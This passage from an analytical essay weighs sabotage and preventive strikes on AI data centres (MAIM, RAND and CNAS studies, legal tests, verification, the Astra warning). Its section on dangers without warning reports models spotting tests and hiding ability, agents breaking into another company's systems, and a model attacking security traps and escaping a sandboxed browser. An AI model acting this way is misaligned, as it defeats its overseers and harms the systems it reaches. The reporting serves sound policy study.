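His defenders reply that states ultimately back every serious law with force, and that members would rarely have to carry out a threat they had announced in advance and applied equally. That is plausible for a small country with no powerful ally, but much less so for the United States, China or Russia, any of which could stay outside the treaty and threaten nuclear retaliation. The great powers would therefore have to agree about the danger before the treaty could work, and if they did agree, they would have much less reason to bomb one another.

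### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that when a country is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to stop the project. They may not survive if the country loses control of the system, and it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control.

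*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper sets out a series of increasingly open attacks, and the last column of the table below compares each step with the attacks on nuclear programmes.

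| Step | What the attacker would do | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what the project is building and where | The photographs from inside Al Kibar |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to spoil the training data or quietly make the system worse | Stuxnet |
| Open cyberattack | Disable the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station | None |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data centre | Osirak |
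| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack things unrelated to AI | Parts of the 2026 war with Iran |

The trigger for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The clearest sign of one would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. A new chatbot or a larger data centre would not be enough.

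Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM describes the position the leading AI powers are already in, and that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. On this reading, they recommend a deterrent, which would lead to no attacks if it worked.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a situation in which states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. But it also recommends that governments build better cyberweapons, make clear to rivals how they would escalate, and put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps would help create the situation the paper describes. They would also leave governments with plans and weapons for an attack if deterrence failed.

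### How sure the threat has to be

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, soon criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of them returned to their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, and saw no obvious point at which to attack.

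Peter Wildeford, an American policy analyst, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay. He argued that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can be almost certain of destroying the attacker in return, while a rival might not notice a dangerous AI project in time or be able to stop it.

A simple calculation shows why this difference matters. Suppose that a state would gain 100 from completing a superintelligence but lose *C* if its rivals stopped the project, where *C* is its investment plus any further damage they do. If the chance of being stopped is *q*, the state will race when its expected gain, (1 − *q*) × 100, is greater than its expected loss, *q* × *C*.

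| What the state loses if rivals stop it | *C* | It holds back only if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The money it invested | 20 | 83% |
| The money, and a costly limited war | 200 | 33% |
| Most of the country, as in a nuclear war | 10,000 | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a state even if it seriously doubts the threat would be carried out, because the punishment would be so terrible. Sabotage mostly denies a state what it hoped to gain from its AI project, so it deters only a state that expects the sabotage to work nearly every time.

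Supporters of MAIM can answer that the ladder gives a rival more than one chance. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would stop the project 87.5% of the time, above the 83% in the first row. But the attempts would not be independent, because a clumsy break-in would lead the target to tighten its security, as Iraq and Iran did when they dispersed their nuclear plants.

Hendrycks and other defenders of the idea also reply that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines, and that fully automated AI research is recognisable enough to serve as one. This reasonably answers the complaint that the threshold is vague, but not the complaint that rivals may see it too late.

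The number of targets an attacker would have to hit also matters. The RAND critics imagined hundreds. A defender of these proposals could say that only a few sites would have enough chips for the most advanced project, and that these are fragile. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an attack on the right component could put a data centre out of action for months or longer. Many such parts come mostly or only from China, and some take several years to get.

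The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that a few dozen very large sites might one day support much of the economy, which would make them tempting targets. It adds that most American and Chinese data centres are in their own countries, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them.

If a strike got through, developers could move the work elsewhere. The trained system is a file, which they can copy to another site in advance. A raid on one data centre is therefore probably more like bombing a centrifuge hall than a reactor. It would destroy expensive machines but leave the knowledge, and perhaps the trained system, intact.

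Using sabotage as a deterrent poses two further difficulties. First, a state has to let its rivals know that it can spoil their projects, but once they know how, they can defend against it. Second, a state will hold back only if it believes that doing so will keep it safe. Covert sabotage takes few resources and is easy to deny, so a rival might sabotage a modest project as readily as an ambitious one. Iran's threshold strategy failed partly because its enemies didn't believe it would stay short of a bomb if they left it alone. Under MAIM, each side would have to promise similar restraint and believe the other's promise.

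### When a government would be tempted

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines how likely preventive war over AI is. They develop a framework of the variables that raise or lower the risk and apply it to AGI. In their account, a state might attack to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure those advantages for itself. The second motive means that a country in the lead could also attack, to protect its lead.

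In the nuclear cases, the pressure to attack depended on how large a shift in power the attacker expected, how confident it was that the rival would get the weapon, how likely a strike was to work, how much harm it would do, and what the alternatives were. We can ask the same questions about AI.

A large shift in power from AGI is less certain than many of its advocates assume. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and that this might not always work. Unlike a bomb, an AI system that can do most office work is not a weapon as soon as a state finishes it, although one that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces would be.

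It is also unclear how determined China is to build AGI. CNAS finds that the goal is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. An American government that assumed every large Chinese data centre was part of a race to AGI could repeat the mistake made over Iraq's aluminium tubes, which could be used for conventional rockets as well as uranium centrifuges.

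The physical effect of a strike would probably be temporary, for the reasons above. A few months might still matter in a close race, especially if the attacker expected to finish first and keep its lead. AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons in this respect. A country that gets the bomb late can still deter the first, but some people expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a permanent lead. A leader who believes that will value even a short delay very highly.

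One argument against a preventive attack is that a war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. In Powell's model of the commitment problem, war makes sense only if it destroys less than half, even if AGI would take the rival from certain defeat to certain victory.

In Powell's model, the weaker side still keeps something in a later peace. But a leader who expects the rival's AI to kill everyone expects to keep nothing, so almost any war that left survivors would look better than waiting. Fear of extinction can therefore justify risks that fear of domination cannot, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky was willing to risk a nuclear exchange.

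A state that is behind can also try to catch up, steal the technology, harden its defences or negotiate. These options avoid starting a war, though they leave the rival's project intact. The danger would be greatest if a leader expected a sudden and permanent loss of power, believed that a strike would work and that the rival would not retaliate heavily, and had given up on the alternatives. US leaders held roughly these beliefs about Iraq in 2003, but they would have to be much more reckless to hold them about China.

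### What CNAS proposed for China

According to several headlines in September 2026, an American think tank wanted to bomb Chinese data centres. The claim also appears in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Its source was the 27 August CNAS study by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official.

Stokes recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out in what circumstances, and how, it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, but his recommendations don't include bombing China. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China builds it first, and to set up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

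The study discusses strikes as an option. According to the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes first considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers bombs and missiles last, as the option that would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". At an online event on 3 September, he said bombing would cross a major threshold in relations with China, and that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

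The headlines were partly right. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions strikes in its title but more accurately summarises the study as a call to begin preparing drills. Stokes assumes that AGI is near or already exists in order to ask what would follow. He takes no position on whether it will arrive, although TechRadar reported that he thinks it is inevitable.

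*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, made little distinction between studying a strike and proposing one, and called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS has close ties to the US government, and warned that once a country can label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat, no country's will be safe. The warning is sound, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in embarrassing Washington. The United States is ahead in the most advanced AI systems, so anyone who accepts preventive attacks on the leading country gives China a better argument for bombing data centers in Virginia than the United States has for bombing those in China.

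The exercise could still help officials think through retaliation in advance, in case a president ever has to decide within days whether to attack. If well run, it might persuade them that no strike would work. But it could also produce a plan that looks ready to use, and rivals who hear of the exercise can't tell which result it had.

### Riding it out

Mueller, one of the critics of MAIM, and fellow RAND researcher Frelinger have proposed an approach that needs no attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to winning the race or slowing it down. They would make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that AI might give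 an adversary.

In nuclear strategy, "rideout" means the ability to absorb an attack and still respond. A state with this ability has less to fear from waiting, or from being wrong about what its rival is building. In terms of the commitment problem, resilience reduces the shift in power that would make a preventive war attractive. It also doesn't require the state to guess when its rival will cross a line.

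Resilience would make MAIM less stable, though, because a rival whose data centres can survive sabotage could race without fear of it. If both sides become hard to sabotage, neither can stop the other from building an uncontrollable system. Frelinger and Mueller's approach is therefore much more attractive to someone who fears a hostile China with AGI than to someone who, like Yudkowsky, fears a system that can kill everyone, since no amount of preparation would help against such a system.

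A related idea is restraint, in which the leading state avoids capabilities that would let it disarm its rivals, and lets them see that it is doing so. This addresses the rivals' fear of being disarmed, but only if they believe the restraint is real. If China thought that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it, a few reassuring gestures would not help much.

### Is an AI project an armed attack?

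By the usual legal tests, training a powerful AI system is not an armed attack, and a plan to train one is not an imminent armed attack. Such a system is a capability, and possessing a capability, even a nuclear weapon, does not by itself give other states a right to use force.

Under the *Caroline* test, a state would have to show that its rival was about to attack with the system and that only force would stop it. Schmitt's looser test still requires the rival to have irrevocably committed itself to attacking. A government might meet this requirement with evidence that an enemy planned to use an AI system to disable the government's nuclear forces as soon as training finished, but not with evidence only that the system would be able to do so.

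Private companies run most of the advanced projects, which makes the case for self-defence weaker still. A company's acts usually count as acts of its government only if the government directs or controls them. The United States and some other countries claim a right to attack armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Many governments dispute this right, which in any case requires an armed attack by the group.

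The danger that a company will lose control of its AI fits the law of self-defence even less well, because self-defence is a response to an attack and losing control is an accident. A state might instead plead necessity, a defence that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001 for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The plea is a poor basis for bombing, because it cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression, and is not open to a state that helped to cause the peril, as a government racing to build the same technology might have done.

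The lower steps of MAIM's ladder are easier to defend. International law has no general ban on espionage. Corrupting a rival's training data would probably fall short of a use of force, though it might still violate the rival's sovereignty, and governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. A cyberattack that wrecks equipment is more serious. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force but reports that its experts disagreed on whether it was an armed attack. If it was, Iran would have been entitled to use force in self-defence. A state that disables a power station to stop an AI project risks giving its target the same right.

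Deterrence raises a separate legal problem because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. If bombing a data centre in peacetime would be illegal, an official policy of threatening to bomb one would be too. A threat of non-forcible sabotage would not break this rule.

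### What a treaty or a mandate would change

A treaty like the one Yudkowsky wants could ban its members from doing large training runs and let inspectors check their chips. Members could then impose sanctions on any member that cheated. They might even agree in advance to let the others use force on their territory, as the members of the African Union did for genocide and other grave crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government withdraws it just before an attack.

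But treaties bind only the states that join them. Yudkowsky's rogue data centre is in a country outside the agreement, so that country would not be violating it. The air strike is the most controversial part of his proposal, and a treaty alone could not make it lawful, because obligations under the UN Charter override those in other treaties.

The Security Council can authorise force against anything it considers a threat to peace, without finding that an attack is imminent. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace in Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws against helping terrorists and other private groups to get them. It could do the same for large AI training runs, then authorise force if a country refused to comply.

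The United States and China could each veto the resolution. They have most of the projects that anyone has proposed attacking, so in practice the Council could act only against third countries. A mandate might be quite useful for stopping a small state from hosting the chips that larger states had agreed not to use, but it could not settle the rivalry that MAIM and the CNAS study are about.

Washington and Beijing would have to settle that directly, and they have made a small start. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After the two leaders met again in September, Axios reported, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another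 exchange by November.

AI training often fails for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for a fault in its own software. An incident channel could help by letting officials call the rival, which would give them some chance of finding out before ordering retaliation. The call would be less useful if the rival were responsible, since covert sabotage works only as long as the saboteur denies it.

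## What an AI capability warning can show, and what acting on it would cost

On 7 August 2026 the American company OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattack. On 1 September it said that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and two days later it released the model widely.

Announcements like these are AI capability warnings, meaning evidence that an AI system or project has, or will soon have, a dangerous ability, whatever its owner intends. A foreign government considering an attack in response would also have to judge how far the project had progressed, what its owner would do with the result, and whether bombing could stop it.

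### What outsiders can see

Large AI projects are hard to hide completely. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so sales records are a good place to start tracing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch's public-source catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

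Data centres also use a lot of power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draw about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of it becomes heat, about five times as much as the Al Kibar reactor would have produced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even public satellite images show the power lines this requires. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because the cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. The chillers on a much smaller data centre look like those on a hospital or hotel.

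| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Nearest nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who owns most of the chips | Where they are and what they are running | Purchases of centrifuge parts |
| Power and cooling | That a large site is running | Whether it is training new models or serving customers | A reactor's heat |
| Construction | A large site before it opens | Its purpose, if the owner disguises it | The plain building at Al Kibar |
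| Published tests | What a developer admits its model can do | Unpublished models and the owner's plans | A state's declarations to the IAEA |
| Stolen documents and insiders | Plans, results and dates | Whether the source is honest and up to date | The photographs from inside Al Kibar, or Curveball's stories |

Iran's uranium was easier to interpret than evidence of AI capability. Inspectors measured it, and dividing the total by 42 kg gave a rough number of bombs. No similar calculation shows what an AI developer can do with a given number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a site drawing the same power could do four times as much after three years with new chips. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability.

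An owner can also change what a data centre does far more easily than what a reactor does. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model just by running different software, and the building can look the same from outside. Centrifuges pose a similar problem, but an inspector in a centrifuge hall can take a sample. A treaty could allow comparable inspections of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks for hidden rooms. No such treaty exists, so governments mostly have to judge from outside.

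### Why seeing the chips may not be enough

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold cites this difficulty in criticising MAIM, a proposal for deterrence by sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that MAIM depends on each side seeing how far the other has progressed, and that neither can see well enough.

Arnold's main complaint is that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better ways of learning from data, which satellites can't photograph. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than the leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

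He adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that they would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. Effective spying is also dangerous, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal it too. The rival therefore has reason to treat even defensive spying as part of the race.

These gaps could produce both false positives and false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. In his example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model design because it needs no unusual construction or purchases.

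The DeepSeek case supports Arnold less than it first seems to. With its R1 model, the Chinese company caught up more cheaply than Americans expected, but it did not give China a commanding lead, and it published the model. A company that took the lead and kept it secret would be a much harder problem.

His point about speed also has an answer. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expects fully automated AI research to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt. Months might be long enough to notice such a project, but that is little time to understand it. American agencies took about six years to go from their first hints of nuclear dealings between North Korea and Syria to confidence that Al Kibar was a reactor.

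Arnold's most worrying argument is that once both sides know they have poor information about each other, each may fear an imminent attack on its data centres and decide to attack first. Such a preemptive attack could happen even if neither side was close to a superintelligence.

### A threshold built for caution

As OpenAI defines it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

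The August announcement rested on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by September the model had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

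OpenAI was right to act in August, before it was sure. The decision rule for preventive attacks shows why the same evidence would not have justified a strike. Acting is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*S*/*L* + *h*) / (*d* + *h*)

where *p* is now the chance that the target, left alone, builds the dangerous system. As before, *S*/*L* is the cost of acting relative to the expected loss, *d* is the share of the danger removed, and *h* is the chance of backlash.

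Suppose that extra safeguards cost a thousandth of the loss they guard against, remove 80% of the danger and provoke nobody. They are worth adding if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 800. A strike that costs a hundredth of the loss, removes 30% of the danger and has a 20% chance of backlash is worth carrying out only if the chance of danger is above 42%.

A company that follows the rule for safeguards will, and should, raise many false alarms. If it raises an alarm about each of 20 models that have a 10% chance of being over the line, on average 18 of the alarms will be false. The company will have delayed those 18 models by a few weeks, and it can lift each delay when better results come in. A government that attacked in response to the same alarms would have bombed 18 projects that lacked the ability.

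OpenAI's later tests suggest that the alarm about Astra was correct, but it would still have been a poor reason to attack. OpenAI uses the Critical level to determine when it needs stronger protections, and it thought it had them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

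The ability that worried OpenAI is also useful for defence. In one test Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers. Businesses use the same model to write software, and researchers can use it for science. An attacker would have to count the loss of that work as part of *S*, or explain why it did not matter.

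A better argument for treating an AI capability as a danger in itself is that AI, unlike uranium, can do harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cyber test. A government might therefore fear a rival's model even if it trusted the rival's leaders. But then it should also fear the models its own companies are building, which it can regulate without attacking another country.

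Attacks based on such warnings would probably also make the warnings rarer. OpenAI said it announced its doubts about Astra to be transparent. A developer that expected its test results to help a foreign air force choose targets would publish less, just as Iran now has a reason to keep inspectors away from its uranium.

### Dangers that produce no warning

Published tests can also miss a danger. Advanced models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and might then behave better than they would in real use or hide some of their ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built traps to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. The simplest explanation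 is that Astra's training worked, but a model better at spotting traps would have produced the same result.

Some models are now too capable for existing tests to measure their full ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the result does not show how much harder a task the model could have managed. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. METR, a research group that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

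A foreign analyst who tried only the public version of Astra would also underestimate it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured Astra's cyber skills on a version with fewer restrictions.

A secret project would publish nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, which sets a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. They caution that their estimate of what satellites can detect relies on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

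*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several places to hide a large data centre. Building one on the seabed is technically possible, but it would require specialised pressure vessels and cable-laying ships that governments can track. A mine would be easier, and an ordinary-looking industrial building easiest, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. The owner would still need power and people, so a leak or an odd pattern of electricity use might reveal the site.

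The visible projects mostly belong to companies that sell to the public and publish at least some test results. A government planning to use AI in a surprise attack would have the strongest reason to hide its project. Bombing whatever satellites can find would therefore hit many commercial projects and might miss the one intended for an attack.

### What the drones did in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres, which began at the start of March 2026, are the best evidence of what physical attacks can do to such buildings. They are an imperfect guide to attacks on AI data centres because the sites provided ordinary cloud services.

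Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (Fortune, 2026). Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut off power, and putting out the fires caused water damage. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments, so much of the harm fell on people with no part in the war.

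AWS said at once that it expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Further strikes followed, and the last reported one was in early April. In its next updates, AWS said it expected repairs to take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that cooling systems had failed, and that a chip shortage and the risk of more fighting would slow repairs.

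The repairs have taken longer than that. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. A zone is a cluster of one or more data centres. AWS designs its regions to keep working if one zone fails, but the attacks on Bahrain had damaged more than one zone there. Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*, a Reuters report, says AWS will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Some customers lost their data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

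Drones can put a data centre out of action for at least half a year, but they did much less to stop the work customers had been doing there. AWS began urging its Bahrain customers to move to other regions after the March strike, and most had moved before a second zone failed in April.

The Emirates are also revising their plans for a large AI data-centre project because of the attacks. They are considering spreading out the buildings, putting some underground and making them blast-resistant.

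### How many months a strike would buy

An AI developer could probably move its work more easily than many of Amazon's customers could move theirs. The most valuable product of training is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the developer can keep copies in several countries. Developers also save their progress during training, so if a bomb destroyed the chips during a run, the developer would lose the work done since the last saved copy and the time it took to find other chips.

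A cluster of 100,000 chips is about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI has counted, but few of the others are idle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a developer that needed other chips would have to take capacity away from paying customers or outbid someone else. The chips would also need fast connections between them, because training on scattered machines is slower. A government that thought the project vital could order companies to give up their chips. Moving the training might then take weeks or a few months, though nobody has had to try it with a leading model.

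Competitors also limit what a strike would gain. Closed models stay on their developers' computers, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of a longer lag for cyber skills, at six to seven months. If bombs destroyed the leading closed project, models of similar ability would probably be available to download within about half a year, and further strikes could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

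That estimate could be too low. Interconnects points out that Epoch's index tests models with simple, standard tools, which gives an incomplete picture of the gap. Companies that are behind also learn from the leaders, so destroying the leader might slow everyone. And a project that had automated its own research might be much more than four months ahead. An attacker could also gain more time by bombing several leading projects at once, but that would mean a much larger war.

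Suppose a strike causes a six-month delay. If the government is worried about the next five years, *d* is 0.1, and raising it to 0.3 would take an 18-month delay. For someone who expects the next two years to settle everything, the same six months makes *d* 0.25. This is one reason people who expect superintelligence very soon find sabotage more attractive.

### From 3% to 100%

Even with a fairly generous *d* of 0.3, the rule can produce almost any threshold. If a strike does 0.3 times as much harm as the loss it is meant to prevent and has a 20% chance of backlash, the threshold is (0.3 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2), or 100%, so no warning could justify it. If it does only 0.01 times as much harm and has no chance of backlash, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.3, or about 3%, so even a weak warning might be enough.

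The more harmful strike isn't justified even without backlash, because it does as much harm as it can prevent. For the less harmful strike, a 20% chance of backlash raises the threshold from 3% to 42%. If *d* is 0.1, that strike's threshold is 10% without backlash and 70% with a 20% chance of it.

The harm a strike could do depends mostly on whether the target has nuclear weapons. The table below is based on the assumption that a strike on a nuclear-armed country has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war and does no other harm. The value of *d* is still 0.3.

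| Expected loss from the rival's AI, compared with a nuclear war | *S*/*L* | Threshold with no backlash | Threshold with 20% backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Equally bad | 0.03 | 10% | 46% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.003 | 1% | 41% |

All these inputs are invented, but they show where people disagree. A 3% risk of nuclear war rules out a strike for someone who thinks a rival's AI would bring economic and political losses, but it matters little to someone who expects that AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky can also largely ignore backlash, since he expects developers to build a superintelligence anyway unless someone stops them. He still has to show that a strike would gain enough time to matter.

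Better evidence could narrow the range for *L*. If tests showed that an AI system could find hidden submarines or disable a country's missile command, the case for fearing a rival's lead would be much stronger. That case will be weaker if the gap between competitors stays at a few months, because no country will be far ahead for long. Wildeford and Delaney note that a lagging country might also steal the leader's weights. Evidence about whether developers can control their most capable models would help show whether the separate fear of an accident is justified.

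Backlash is harder to measure without attacking someone. One clue is whether developers slow down voluntarily when a test worries them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. A strike during that time would have hit a company that was already slowing down, and might have persuaded the American government to take over the project and speed it up. Governments can also watch whether their rivals start to disperse and bury their data centres, though a rival might do that because it already expects an attack.

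An attacker can easily establish whether a target has nuclear weapons, but predicting what the target would do with them is much harder. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy review of 2018, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Military exercises and past responses to sabotage could give an attacker some idea of whether to believe such threats. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is almost no help, because none of the countries bombed had a nuclear weapon at the time.
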